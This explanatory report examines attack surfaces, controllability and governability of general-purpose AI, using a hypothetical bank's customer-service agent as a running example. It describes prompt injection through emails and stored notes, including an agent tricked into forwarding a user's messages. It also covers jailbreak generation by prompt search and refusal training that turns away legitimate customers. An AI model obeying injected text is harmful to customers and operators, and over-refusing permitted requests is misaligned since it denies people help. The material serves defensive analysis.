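# Attack surfaces and governability of general-purpose generative AI systems

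## Attack surface, stack and governability: the basic terms

A general-purpose AI system is a computer system that can perform many different tasks, including tasks that nobody specified when its model was trained. ChatGPT, which drafts letters, writes program code and answers questions about photographs, is the best-known example. Most such systems are also generative, meaning that they produce new text, images, audio or code instead of choosing from a fixed set of answers, so the range of possible outputs is enormous. They run on a stack, meaning the layers from chips and drivers through serving software and the model to tools and the application, and different organisations make these layers. The range of outputs and the division of the stack among organisations affect both a system's attack surface and its governability. The attack surface is all the points at which an attacker can put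 something into the system, take something out of it or change its behaviour. Governability is how far responsible people can foresee, detect, correct and stop what the system does, and establish who answers for it.

A task-specific AI system does one defined job and produces a fixed kind of output. *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems* (Patro, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) expresses the contrast with general-purpose systems as degrees of freedom in output, the number of values in an answer that can vary independently.

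Suppose a bank runs one system of each kind. Its loan classifier takes the figures from an application form (income, existing debts, length of employment) and returns "approve" or "refuse". Its customer-service assistant reads customers' emails, searches the bank's records, writes replies and issues refunds when the bank has overcharged them. The bank trained the classifier on its own past loans. The assistant runs on a language model that an outside company trained and hosts, and the bank's programmers wrote the software that connects the model to the mailbox, records and payment system.

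### From tokens to agents

The model is the trained network alone: a large set of numerical weights, arranged in layers, that turns an input into an output. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words and punctuation marks, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes for every token in the vocabulary the probability that it comes next:

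$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, x_2, \dots, x_t)$$

Software around the model picks one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end of the sequence and feeds the longer sequence back in. This repeats, a few hundred times for a short email, until the software picks a token that marks the end of the answer. After the phrase "four score and seven", for example, the most likely next word is "years" (Rescorla, 2026, *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security*). The software usually draws the token at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can produce different answers.

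The weights come from training, which has several stages. In pre-training, the developer adjusts them until the model predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. In post-training, the developer refines the result with smaller sets of examples, and by rewarding some outputs and penalising others. No programmer writes a rule such as "never refund more than the customer paid" into the network at any stage. Ordinary software consists of such rules and, bugs aside, mostly follows them. Rescorla points out that nobody can reliably predict how a trained model will behave on a new input, even one very similar to the training examples. This is also true of the bank's classifier if it is a neural network, but its worst error is a wrong "approve" or a wrong "refuse".

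A model becomes a system when developers combine it with other components. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), for example, describes OpenAI's GPT-5 as a model and ChatGPT as a system that joins several models to a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. A system may also contain a guard, a separate component that checks inputs, outputs or actions and blocks those that break a rule.

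An agent is a system that uses tools to pursue a goal over several steps, with little or no human oversight. A tool can be anything from a calendar lookup to a program that runs commands on the user's computer. The model still only outputs tokens, and a piece of ordinary software, the agent wrapper, turns some of them into actions. In the bank, the loop that Rescorla describes would run roughly like this:

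1. A customer writes that the bank has charged her twice. The wrapper sends her email to the model, together with a list of the available tools and a description of each.
2. Instead of a reply, the model outputs a specially structured request that names the records search and her account.
3. The wrapper recognises the request, runs the search and passes the result back to the model without notifying anyone.
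4. The model outputs a request for a refund of the second charge. The wrapper makes the payment and passes back a confirmation.
5. The model outputs an ordinary reply, and the wrapper emails it to the customer.

To let the assistant close accounts as well, the bank would only have to add a tool and describe it, without retraining the model. This makes agents easy to extend, but it also means that the assistant's power can grow considerably in an afternoon. At every round, the model receives the bank's instructions, the customer's email and the search results as a single sequence of tokens. Prompt injection depends on this arrangement. In this type of attack, a system follows text as an instruction when it should treat that text as data.

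### Measuring an attack surface

The idea of an attack surface is older than language models. In *Measuring Relative Attack Surfaces*, Howard, Pincus and Wing proposed comparing versions of a program by counting opportunities for attack instead of bugs. They listed twenty features of Microsoft Windows that attackers had often used, such as open network connections and enabled guest accounts, weighted each by how likely an attack through it was, and added up the weighted counts for each of seven versions. Windows Server 2003 had the smallest surface. The results matched the versions' reputations, but this is weak evidence because the experts who chose the weights presumably knew those reputations. The results also matched how susceptible the versions were to worms such as Code Red and Nimda, which is stronger evidence.

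But the method needed an expert to choose the features and the weights. When Manadhata and Wing tried it on four versions of Linux, they found no principled way to set the weights, so they counted every feature equally. They later offered a systematic replacement in *An Attack Surface Metric* (2011), which they also developed in a book chapter, *A Formal Model for a System's Attack Surface* (2011).

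Their replacement begins from the fact that many attacks require the attacker to send data into a system or receive data from it. Around the system they place an environment with three parts: a user, who is the attacker; other systems; and a store of persistent data such as files and cookies. A direct entry point is a method, that is, a routine in the system's code, which receives data from this environment. It can do so in three ways:

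- the user or another system calls the method and passes data to it;
- the method reads an item from the data store;
- the method calls a routine in another system and receives the result.

Exit points are the methods through which data leaves the system. Channels are the connections, such as network sockets, that an attacker can use to reach the system. Untrusted data items are the persistent items that an entry point reads or an exit point writes. They let an attacker act indirectly, by changing a file that the system will open later.

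These resources do not all matter equally. Manadhata and Wing weight each one by the damage an attacker could do with it, divided by the effort the attacker would need. With $M$ for the entry and exit points, $C$ for the channels, $I$ for the untrusted data items, $d$ for damage potential and $e$ for effort, the measurement consists of three sums:

$$\left(\sum_{m \in M}\frac{d(m)}{e(m)},\ \ \sum_{c \in C}\frac{d(c)}{e(c)},\ \ \sum_{i \in I}\frac{d(i)}{e(i)}\right)$$

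A method that runs with administrator's rights counts for more than the same method without them. The metric keeps separate sums for methods and channels. If one program is more exposed than another in its methods but less exposed in its channels, the metric therefore can't rank them overall.

The bank's two systems look like this in those terms:

| | Loan classifier | Customer-service assistant |
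|---|---|---|
| Entry points | Routines that receive the form fields, load the model file and read the approval threshold | Routines that read emails and attachments, load the bank's instructions and tool descriptions, and receive search results, payment confirmations and the hosted model's output |
| Exit points | Routines that return the decision and write the log | Routines that send replies, search queries and refund orders, pass text to the model's host and write the log |
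| Channels | The application website and the bank's internal network | The mail server and the connections to the model's host, the records and the payment system |
| Untrusted data items | Stored applications, the model file and the settings file | The mailbox, customer records with free-text notes, the instruction file and the log |

Some parts of the assistant's attack surface are easy to overlook. Each request to the hosted model sends customer data outside the bank, so it is an exit point even when the assistant sends no email. If the assistant also saves a summary of each email in the records' free-text notes, a sentence that a stranger wrote in March can re-enter the model's input in June through a database that the bank regards as its own.

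The number of parties also differs. Rescorla counts model providers, the sources of their training data, customers, outside data and outside systems among the independent and mutually suspicious actors in a typical deployment. Misbehaviour by any of them can make the whole system misbehave. In one of his examples, a malicious email causes the email agent that summarises it to send the user's messages to the attacker. That attack needs both an entry point and an exit point. Strangers can use the classifier's application form as an entry point, but they receive only a single word back.

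Manadhata and Wing apply the metric only to similar systems, such as two versions of one program or two file servers that do the same work. A loan classifier and an email assistant are too different to compare this way, but the assistant can be compared with and without its refund tool. The version with the tool clearly has the larger attack surface, because the tool adds an exit point with high damage potential that an attacker can reach with about the effort of writing an email.

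Even here the metric fits a language-model system imperfectly. In ordinary software, the routine that reads mail would get a low weight because it has few privileges. In the assistant, however, the text this routine lets in can influence every later tool request, including refunds, so its damage potential is that of the most powerful tool the assistant can use. Scoring each routine by its own privileges would miss this. The sums also don't measure how many different harmful emails would work.

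The metric also does not measure the quality of the code, since a system may have few or many flaws whatever the size of its surface. Manadhata and Wing recommend reducing the surface because software will ship with undiscovered flaws, and a smaller surface makes them harder to exploit and limits the damage. Rescorla reports much the same reasoning as current best practice for agents, which is to assume that the model will misbehave and restrict what it can do when that happens.

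### Controllability and governability

Controllability is how far chosen inputs or settings can bring a system's outputs into a desired set from any starting point. The notion comes from control theory, the mathematics of steering machines and processes. Let $x$ be the state in which the system starts, $u$ an input that the controller may choose, $f(x,u)$ the resulting output and $D$ the desired set. The system is fully controllable with respect to $D$ if

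$$\text{for every } x \text{ there is a } u \text{ such that } f(x,u) \in D.$$

When a model's output involves random draws, the condition has to be probabilistic, for instance that the output lands in $D$ at least 99 times in 100.

The assistant's starting point is the text already in the model's input, including the customer's message, and the desired set might be all replies that state the bank's refund rules correctly. If no instruction from the bank can produce such a reply to long, angry emails, the assistant is not fully controllable, even if it handles short, polite ones well. The classifier is much easier to control. It has two possible outputs, and if it compares a score with a threshold, moving the threshold is enough to turn any refusal into an approval.

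The definition does not restrict who chooses the input. An assistant that follows instructions closely is easy for the bank to steer. If it follows instructions inside emails equally well, anyone who knows the bank's email address can steer it just as easily.

Governability concerns the people and institutions around the system. The word has an official use in military policy. The U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence* (2020) lists five principles, the last of which is "Governable". It commits the Department to designing AI capabilities that fulfil their intended functions, making them able to detect and avoid unintended consequences, and keeping "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". NATO's 2021 AI strategy also includes a principle of governability, with disengagement and deactivation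 among the remedies.

People often reduce governability to an off switch. According to PBS's *Pentagon adopts new ethical principles for using AI in war*, Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then directed the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, said "governable" means there must be a way to disengage or deactivate a system. The official wording is broader, since an off switch is of little use to an operator who has not noticed a problem. According to Brookings' *Assessing ethical AI principles in defense*, the advisory board that drafted the recommendations also held that scale, time and cost rule out keeping humans constantly "in the loop", and recommended systems that can shut themselves off when they begin to go wrong. For the bank, that could mean a rule in the payment system that blocks all refunds once the hourly total passes a limit.

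Other Pentagon principles cover who answers for a system. "Responsible" keeps U.S. Department of Defense personnel responsible for development, deployment and use, and "Traceable" requires methods, data sources and documentation that an auditor can examine. Governability in the wider sense includes all of this. Under another principle, "Reliable", the Department committed to giving AI capabilities "explicit, well-defined uses" and to testing them within those uses. The loan classifier fits this requirement well. The assistant's job is also defined, but the underlying model can do much more, and tests within the defined use do not cover those other capabilities.

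Bengio and colleagues use "control" for the ability to influence a system's behaviour in a desired way, including adjusting or halting it. It is useful for the bank to separate the two ideas, because it can have either without the other. It may be able to cut the assistant off from the payment system within a minute, keep a complete log and name a manager who answers for every refund, and still have no instruction that reliably keeps false statements out of the replies. The classifier could present the opposite problem. Changing its threshold reliably changes its decisions, but if three departments can change the threshold and none of them records the change, nobody can later establish who answers for a refused loan.

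### Checklist, audit and certification

Outsiders such as customers, regulators and insurers cannot see most of this themselves, so they have to rely on someone else's judgement. The value of that judgement depends on who makes it, what they compare the system with and what they produce.

A checklist is a fixed list of known risks or required measures. Someone, usually from the team that builds or runs a system, compares the system against it. The bank's checklist might include whether the assistant logs every refund and whether anyone has tested it on hostile emails. The result is a set of ticks and gaps, where a tick means only that someone answered yes.

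An audit is an examination that tests claims against evidence and ends in a reported conclusion. Bengio and colleagues define it as a formal review of whether an organisation or system complies with standards, policies or procedures, carried out either by the organisation itself or by an independent third party. A bank that says it has had an audit may therefore have audited itself. To test the claim that the assistant logs every refund, an auditor would compare the log with the payment records and look for refunds that appear in only one of them. The report would state what the auditor found and which records the auditor could see.

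Certification is a formal statement by an authorised body that a product, process or organisation meets a stated standard. The body often relies on an audit, and it issues a certificate that a customer or regulator can accept without reading the evidence. The certificate's meaning depends on the standard and on what the body certified. ISO/IEC 42001, for example, is a standard for AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures by which an organisation runs its AI. A bank can use a certificate under this standard to show that its procedures met the standard, but not that the assistant will ignore a refund instruction in a stranger's email.

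## The range of outputs: how large it is and how far it can be controlled

A test, instruction or certificate can only cover behaviour that somebody thought to include, so it matters how many different things a system can do. The bank's loan classifier can only approve or refuse. The number of things the assistant can do depends on which outputs count as different.

### Degrees of freedom in output

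Patro and colleagues sort systems into two types by their degrees of freedom in output, the largest number of values that can vary independently in the answer to one input. In Type-1 systems, such as classifiers, search engines and rule-based translators, this number is constant or depends on input size in a known way. In Type-2 systems, the general-purpose ones, it is "non-deterministically high". Patro and colleagues argue that this difference explains why general-purpose systems carry newer and more severe risks, including fabricated facts and leaked training data.

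Their appendix derives the number of degrees of freedom for several Type-1 systems. The output of a classifier with $n$ classes can be written as a list of $n$ numbers, with a 1 for the chosen class and a 0 for every other. Any $n-1$ of these numbers determine the last, so the classifier has $n-1$ degrees of freedom. The loan classifier therefore has one. A search engine that picks the best $k$ of $n$ documents also has $n-1$, because its output can be written as a list of $n$ zeros and ones that must add up to $k$, so the last entry again follows from the rest. A system that predicts $n$ unrelated quantities has $n$. A rule-based chatbot, which moves between prepared screens according to the customer's choices, has none, because the rules determine every reply.

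The number of degrees of freedom is different from the number of possible outputs. A search engine that returns 10 of 1,000 documents has 999 degrees of freedom but about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ possible results. Like the loan classifier, a system that sets a customer's interest rate has one degree of freedom, but it can return thousands of different rates.

The scores of zero are also questionable. The chatbot scores zero because the derivation takes its rules as given. The loan classifier's weights determine its answer to each application form just as completely, so it would also score zero if the derivation took its weights as given. The same is true of a language model whose software always picks the most probable token.

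The appendix has no derivation for Type-2 systems. Patro and colleagues describe these systems' possible text responses as "usually uncountably infinite", which can't be right for replies of limited length in a finite vocabulary. Extending their own argument about classifiers gives a finite number of degrees of freedom. If each position in a reply is a choice among 100,000 tokens, it has 99,999 degrees of freedom, and a reply of 100 tokens has just under ten million. The gap between one degree of freedom and ten million is real, and the two types are a reasonable way to describe it, but they differ in scale, and nobody has derived the line between them.

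### Counting the possible replies

Counting the strings directly is simpler. With 100,000 possible tokens and 100 positions, the number of different replies is

$$100{,}000^{100} = (10^5)^{100} = 10^{500},$$

against two for the loan classifier. Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, prove the general version: after $\tau$ tokens, a language model can have produced at most as many different outputs as the vocabulary size raised to the power $\tau$.

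This number is a flawed measure of risk. Doubling the length of the reply squares it, to $10^{1000}$, but a two-paragraph letter is plainly not $10^{500}$ times as dangerous as a one-paragraph letter. As Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) point out in *Taming AI Bots*, most of the strings are also gibberish that the model will practically never produce. If only five tokens are plausible at each position, the count falls to $5^{100}$, or about $10^{70}$, which is still far more replies than anyone could read.

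Many of the remaining replies mean the same thing. Soatto and colleagues define a meaning as an equivalence class, a set of sentences that some chosen rule treats as the same. Two sentences can belong to one class without sharing a word. The rule has to come from outside the text, usually from human judgement, and two people may judge the same sentence differently.

The bank could sensibly group replies by their consequences. "We have refunded £20" and "Your £20 is on its way" belong in the same group, along with millions of other phrasings. "We have refunded £2,000" belongs in a different group, although it differs from the first reply by only two zeros and a comma. The number of possible replies then matters much less than how often each group occurs in ordinary use, how much harm it does, and whether somebody can produce it on purpose.

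Research on prompting suggests that the bank can't assume nobody can obtain a reply just because that reply almost never occurs.

### Improbable outputs are often reachable

Bhargava, Looi and colleagues (2023), in *What's the Magic Word?*, took passages from Wikipedia and chose a target token for each. They searched automatically for a prompt of at most ten tokens that, placed before the passage, made the target the model's most probable next token. They call an output reachable if such a prompt exists. A model is $k$-$\epsilon$ controllable on a set of passage-target pairs if, for at least a fraction $1-\epsilon$ of the pairs, some prompt of at most $k$ tokens reaches the target.

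The tests covered Falcon-7b, Falcon-40b and Llama-7b, three openly available models of that period. When the target was the token that actually came next in Wikipedia, the search succeeded more than 97% of the time on 5,000 passages. When the target was one of the model's 75 most likely next tokens, the search succeeded at least 85% of the time in every model, though on only 25 passages. When targets were drawn evenly from the whole ranking, from the most likely token to the least likely, the search succeeded 46% of the time on Falcon-7b.

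The search reached 46% of the targets. The true share may be higher, since a failed search doesn't prove that no prompt exists. Among the targets the search reached, those near the bottom of the model's ranking needed prompts about as long as those near the top, and adding four or fewer tokens made some of the least likely tokens the most likely. A low initial probability therefore didn't guarantee that a target was out of reach.

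Bhargava and colleagues also looked for outputs that are provably out of reach. They studied self-attention, the part of a language model in which the representations of different tokens exchange information. Take the output that a self-attention layer would give for the existing text alone, and measure the part of it that points away from the desired output. For the token in position $i$, call the size of this part $\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert$. No added input of $k$ tokens can produce the desired output if, for any $i$,

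$$\lVert Y^{\max,i}_{x,\perp} \rVert > k\,\gamma_i ,$$

where $\gamma_i$ depends on the layer's weights, the existing text and the maximum size of the added tokens' representations. Put loosely, the existing text pulls the layer's output in the wrong direction, and each added token can offset only so much of the pull. But the right-hand side grows with $k$, so a longer input leaves fewer outputs provably out of reach, and customers can write long emails. The result also covers a single layer, while a model stacks many of them.

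These experiments controlled one token at a time, so they provide little evidence about whether a stranger could dictate a whole letter. One token can still be enough to name a tool or change a "no" to a "yes". The search also used the model's internal gradients, which someone who only sends emails to a hosted model cannot access.

Soatto and colleagues had earlier used a proof to argue more broadly that a well-trained model can reach any meaning with some small probability, and that, under further conditions, suitable prompts can steer it to any meaning almost with certainty. An adversary could therefore steer it anywhere, but a designer could also build the sampling process to avoid undesirable meanings. The proof covers only meaningful sentences, and Soatto and colleagues concede that it does not apply to a model fed gibberish. This gap matters for security because the prompts that a computer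 search finds need not be meaningful. *Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* (2025) describes the proof as resting on strong assumptions.

Prompts are one of several possible control inputs. *When control meets large language models* (Nosrati, Tepljakov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, also covers edits to the model's parameters and interventions in its activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing text. A bank that rents a model through someone else's service can usually change only the prompt.

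### Dialogue as a control process

Cheng and colleagues, who work at Apple, Universitat Pompeu Fabra and Stanford, wanted a method that makes no assumptions about how the model works inside. They treat a conversation as a control process with these parts:

- the state $x_t$ is the opening text at turn 0 and the model's latest output at every later turn;
- the input $u_t$ is what the user or designer contributes, usually a prompt;
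- the dynamics $\phi$ are the model itself, which turns the conversation so far into the next output;
- the readout $h$ is a measurement of that output, such as its length or a score for its formality.

In symbols,

$$x_t = \phi(x_{t-1},\dots,x_0;\ u_{t-1},\dots,u_0), \qquad y_t = h(x_t).$$

The reachable set from an opening text $x_0$ contains every measured value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce by turn $t$:

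$$\mathcal{R}(x_0,\mathcal{U},t) = \{\,y : \text{some } u_0,\dots,u_{t-1} \in \mathcal{U} \text{ give } y_t = y\,\}.$$

The controllable set contains the values that are reachable from every opening text, so it is the overlap of all the reachable sets. In practice, Cheng and colleagues require only that a value be reachable from a share of at least $1-\alpha$ of the openings. Their toy example has four openings (an empty start, "Hi", "Hello" and "Hey"), and the user asks for sentences of various lengths. If the user can reach each of the lengths 2, 3, 5 and 8 from three of the four openings, those lengths form the controllable set for $\alpha = 0.25$.

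The readout sorts outputs by their consequences. The bank could use a readout with two values, one for replies that state the refund rules correctly and one for replies that don't. For a continuous measurement, Cheng and colleagues divide the scale into bins and accept a small error. A formality score between 0 and 1 with a tolerance of 0.1, for example, needs ten bins.

### How many samples are enough

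Nobody can try every input, so Cheng and colleagues estimate the reachable set by sampling. The tester chooses a distribution of inputs, draws $m$ of them at random, runs the conversations and records which of the $N$ possible values appear. The tester also sets a threshold $p$, below which an outcome is too rare to count, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ of missing something above that threshold. The required number of samples is

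$$m \ge \max\left(N,\ \frac{\log(\delta/N)}{\log(1-p)}\right).$$

If a value has probability at least $p$, one sample misses it with probability at most $1-p$, and all $m$ samples miss it with probability at most $(1-p)^m$. There are at most $N$ such values, so the chance of missing any of them is at most $N(1-p)^m$. Setting this equal to $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives the fraction in the formula. The formula also includes the term $N$ because $m$ samples can contain at most $m$ different values.

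That term explains why the sorting has to come first. If every string counted as its own value, the formula would demand at least $10^{500}$ samples. With two values and $\delta = 0.05$, the requirement depends almost entirely on how rare an outcome the tester wants to catch:

| Rarest outcome covered ($p$) | Samples needed |
|---|---|
| 1 in 20 | 72 |
| 1 in 100 | 368 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,688 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3.7 million |

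For $p = 0.01$, the calculation is $\log(0.025)/\log(0.99) \approx 367.04$, which rounds up to 368 samples. The number of values matters much less. With 100 values instead of two, the same threshold requires 757 samples.

Cheng and colleagues tested the bound on one case, using 10,000 responses from the model Gemma3-4B to approximate the true distribution. The formula required 104 samples, but about 40 were enough.

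Suppose the bank draws 368 emails from last month's mail and the assistant states the refund rules correctly in all 368 replies. The bank can then rule out, at the chosen level of confidence, a false-reply rate of 1% or more, but it has learned very little about rarer errors. If one reply in a thousand is false, a test of this size will find no false replies about 69% of the time. At 10,000 emails a day, the assistant would then send about ten false replies daily. The same limit applies to any attempt to bound a failure rate by testing.

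The guarantee also applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew the inputs. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that a new choice of inputs, opening texts or readout needs a new analysis. For security, this limit is a bigger problem than rarity. An outcome belongs to the reachable set if *some* input produces it, but the sample can only be relied on to find outcomes that occur with probability $p$ or more when inputs arrive at random. An attacker doesn't draw emails at random from last month's mail. If one peculiar sentence triggers a false reply every time, and no customer has ever written it, the test will almost certainly miss it.

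So the method is better at showing that something can happen than that it can't. One false reply in the sample proves that false replies are possible, but a sample without any doesn't rule out false replies that are rare or that only unusual prompts trigger. This limitation is less serious for a control that the bank itself operates, because the bank knows which prompts it intends to use.

Controllability needs more work than reachability, since the tester must repeat the exercise for many opening texts. The required number of openings is

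$$k \ge \frac{\log(\epsilon\,\delta_C)}{\log(1-\alpha)},$$

where $\epsilon$ limits how much the estimated set may wrongly include and $\delta_C$ is the accepted chance of exceeding that limit. With $\alpha = 0.1$ and both other values at 0.05, this means 57 openings. Each one needs its own set of samples, and each set needs a stricter $\delta$ to keep the overall confidence at 95%. For the bank's two-valued readout and $p = 0.01$, the total exceeds 50,000 conversations. That is affordable for an automatic readout and hopeless for one that needs a person to read every reply.

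### What the experiments found

Cheng and colleagues applied the method to three small language models, with $p = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.1$. They asked each model for text with a particular property. When the result was wrong, they told the model how it had missed and let it try again, for up to five turns. They ran each task without examples and with five worked examples in the first prompt. The table gives the share of the requested range that was controllable with the examples.

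| Task | SmolLM3-3B | Qwen3-4B | Gemma3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text of a given formality | Not fully controllable | 100% | 100% |
| String of 1 to 10 characters | Below 80% | Below 80% | 80% |
| Sentence with a given average word length | 18% | 7% | 61% |
| An even or an odd number | Not fully controllable | 100% | Unclear |

Gemma3-4B's result on even and odd numbers is unclear because the paper contradicts itself. The main text reports strong results with almost perfect calibration, but the appendix reports that the model is not controllable over both values.

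No model did well on every task, and success on one task did not reliably predict success on another. Without the examples, none of the three was fully controllable on formality within five turns. Feedback also helped less than one might expect. When Cheng and colleagues asked Qwen3-4B for a text that was 96.31% formal, its first attempt scored 99.72%. After they told it the score and that the text was too formal, its next three attempts scored 99.64%, 99.62% and 99.64%.

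The best of the image models tested, FLUX-s, had a median error of about 3.5 objects when prompted to draw between 0 and 20 objects on a white background. The models also tended to put objects in the centre of the picture, regardless of the position the prompt specified.

The saturation task, which concerns how vivid the colours are, shows that a model can be controllable without following requests reliably. FLUX-s and another model, SDXL, could produce the whole range of saturation levels, so they had full coverage by the formal definition. But the level they produced had almost no correlation with the level requested, so the user can't tell which prompt will give a particular result. SmolLM3-3B had the opposite problem with even and odd numbers. It usually gave the right kind of number but failed after some opening texts, so it was not controllable. The bank would need a model that is both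 controllable and responsive to requests, because an instruction that works on average may still fail on the long, angry emails, and staff can't use an instruction that works on every email until somebody finds it.

It is uncertain how much of this carries over to the models behind commercial assistants. Cheng and colleagues compared versions of Qwen from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters (adjustable weights) and found that larger ones were more controllable. But when asked for a given level of formality without being shown examples, even the largest missed it by about 0.25 on average, where random guessing would miss by a third. They tested no language model above 14 billion parameters, and the leading commercial models are much more capable than those they tested, so the results don't show that a leading commercial model can't write a ten-letter string on request. The finding that control varies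 by task and opening text is more likely to carry over, but someone would have to measure it.

### Narrowing the range, and what it costs

If a wide range of outputs is hard to test and steer, the bank could narrow it. Patro and colleagues warn against doing this by forcing a general-purpose system back into the rigid form of a task-specific one, which loses what made it useful. They prefer to keep the wide range and steer the system with a combination of techniques, such as retrieving documents for it to rely on and enforcing rules on its output. But they rate these techniques by judgement and do not measure how much any of them reduces the system's usefulness. Trying three kinds of restriction on the bank's assistant makes these losses easier to see.

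**Fixed output formats** restrict the form of the reply. The bank could write 40 standard letters and let the model choose a letter and a refund in whole pounds, from £0 to £50. That makes $40 \times 51 = 2{,}040$ possible outputs, and the bank's lawyers can read every letter in advance. Asking for a format in the prompt does not guarantee it. When Cheng and colleagues asked for only an integer, some replies contained no readable integer. The software that picks the tokens can guarantee the format by discarding every token that would break it.

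This format makes the answers less helpful. A customer who asks whether a refund will arrive before her rent is due gets the nearest standard letter or waits for a member of staff. The model can also still pick the wrong letter or the wrong amount. Designers will be strongly tempted to add a free-text field "for anything else", but one such field of 100 tokens would again allow all $10^{500}$ strings.

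**Permitted-action lists** restrict what the system does but not what it says. For example, the agent wrapper could carry out a refund request only if it names the account that was charged and asks for no more than £50. Ordinary software makes this check, so it works even when the model behaves badly. However, a customer overcharged by £80 has to wait for a person to approve the refund, and every new service needs a new entry on the list. The list also needs a limit on total refunds, because a hundred permitted refunds of £50 would cost the bank £5,000. Even with these limits, the assistant could still tell a customer that she is entitled to £500.

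**Refusal training** changes the model itself. During post-training, the developer rewards the model for declining certain requests, which makes outputs that comply with them less probable but not impossible. The usual formula for turning a model's scores into probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, and Bhargava and colleagues' results show that a few added tokens can greatly raise a small probability. They note that other researchers had already used one of their search methods to generate jailbreaks, inputs that make a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse.

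Refusal training is attractive because it keeps the assistant's conversation flexible, but it can't make the assistant refuse exactly the requests the bank wants refused. A customer who asks how criminals copy bank cards may be planning a fraud, or may have just found a strange payment on her statement. A model that refuses both fails the second kind of customer, who is more common. The bank can't easily correct this, because the model's developer chose the training examples.

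A wrong payment does more harm than a clumsy sentence, so the bank could reasonably put strict limits on the payment tool and allow more freedom in the replies. It would still need a way to detect bad replies, as well as wrong payments that fall within the limits.

### Catching an error before the system acts

*Silent Commitment Failure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Ruddell, 2026), a preprint released without peer review, proposes a way to measure governability. It defines governability as how far a model's errors can be detected before the model commits to an output, and corrected once detected. This definition is narrower than the one used so far because it leaves out who answers for the system. Ruddell classes a model as "Governable" on a task if its errors are both detectable and correctable, "Monitor Only" if they are only detectable, "Steer Blind" if they are only correctable,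 and "Ungovernable" if they are neither.

He began with six models of at most 7 billion parameters. Three couldn't follow the test instructions reliably, so he ran the detection test on the other three, Phi-3-mini, Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. His detector reads the model's internal state as it generates each token and checks for a disturbance that would indicate the model is heading towards a wrong answer. He used prompts that lead the model to either a right or a wrong answer, so that he could compare the two on the same task.

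In the main example, the model must take 8, double it, subtract 4, then multiply by the number of steps taken so far. Ruddell gives 36 as the correct answer. The misleading prompt counts reading the problem as a step, which leads to 48. Phi-3-mini answered 48, but the detector registered a disturbance at token 37, 57 tokens before the model committed to its answer at token 94. On ordinary consumer hardware, that gap would give a monitoring program between one and two seconds, long enough to block a tool request. Mistral-7B-Instruct also answered 48, but it committed at token 10 and showed no disturbance. Ruddell calls this "silent commitment failure" and puts Llama in the same class, but shows no readings for Llama.

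In a separate test of correction, both Phi-3-mini and Mistral-7B-Instruct accepted corrections well. He classes Phi-3-mini as Governable and Mistral as Steer Blind. He did not complete this test for Llama.

The main claim, that two of three models fail silently, thus rests on one published trial for one model and none for the other. The repeated trials also weaken the positive result. When Ruddell ran the puzzle 50 times with random sampling, the detector found a disturbance in Phi-3-mini in only 17 runs. The model locked into an answer in 48 runs, 31 of them without warning. The 50 comparison runs for Mistral used the base model instead of the instruction-tuned version he had classified.

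A deeper problem is that the puzzle may not contain an error at all. The misleading prompt redefines a "step", and under that definition 48 is the correct answer, so a model that gives it without showing inner conflict may simply be following instructions. Ruddell's other published probe has the same weakness, since its prompt tells the model to calculate $2 + 3 \times 6$ in the wrong order. The detector may therefore respond to a clash between an instruction and the model's habits rather than to a mistake. Ruddell did collect ordinary mistakes, but he reports no detector readings for them. For example, when asked how long it takes to cut a rope into three pieces at one minute per cut, three models answered three minutes instead of two.

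Ruddell also claims that the warning signal is fixed in pre-training and that light fine-tuning, a small amount of further training, can't add it. His evidence is the ratio of the detector's reading under a misleading prompt to its reading under a correct one. This ratio was about 68 for Phi-3-mini and stayed between 0.98 and 1.30 for Mistral's base model, before and after two kinds of fine-tuning. But the ratio hides how far one kind of fine-tuning cut both of Mistral's readings, from 111 to 2.3 under the correct prompt and from 144 to 2.2 under the misleading one. Readings that fall by a factor of about 50 after light fine-tuning are hardly fixed in pre-training. Ruddell also acknowledges that the two models differ in their training data and methods as well as their architecture.

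The results are hard to check because the author provides the detector's formulas only on request. He also discloses that he founded a company that sells governability assessments based on this method. The findings may still be correct, but they are too weak to support his proposal that such measurements become a standard part of pre-deployment evaluation.

It is still useful to separate detection from correction, and to note that both can vary with the task and the sampling settings. But Ruddell goes too far when he says it is impossible to intervene before the action without an internal signal. In the bank's assistant, a finished refund request is a string of tokens until the wrapper carries it out. The wrapper can check whether the customer paid twice before it sends any money, and that check works equally well whether or not the model was "hesitant". Ruddell himself recommends external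 verification for models with silent errors, and for a payment the bank's own records provide it. A false sentence in a reply is harder to catch this way, because the wrapper would first have to work out what the sentence claims and then find a record to compare it with.

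## Attacks through the words and files a system reads

Anyone who knows the bank's email address can send text to its assistant. The assistant has to read that text to be useful, and what it reads can change what it does next. An attacker therefore doesn't need a password, access to the bank's computers or programming skills. Attackers can also use anything else that reaches the model, including attachments, web pages, search results and notes in customer records.

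### Why the cure for databases doesn't carry over

Programmers faced a similar problem with databases in the 1990s. A website that looks up customers by name might insert the visitor's text directly into a command written in SQL, a language for querying databases. If the visitor types SQL instead of a name, the database runs it as part of the command. This attack is called SQL injection, and parameterised queries reliably prevent it. The website sends the command and the visitor's text separately, so the database never runs the text as a command.

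In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, which the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published in December 2025, David C argues that comparing the two is dangerous, although they look similar. A database engine handles commands and values differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from the tokens so far, so the bank has no separate channel for sending it the customer's email. He concludes that there may never be a fix that eliminates prompt injection the way parameterised queries eliminate SQL injection.

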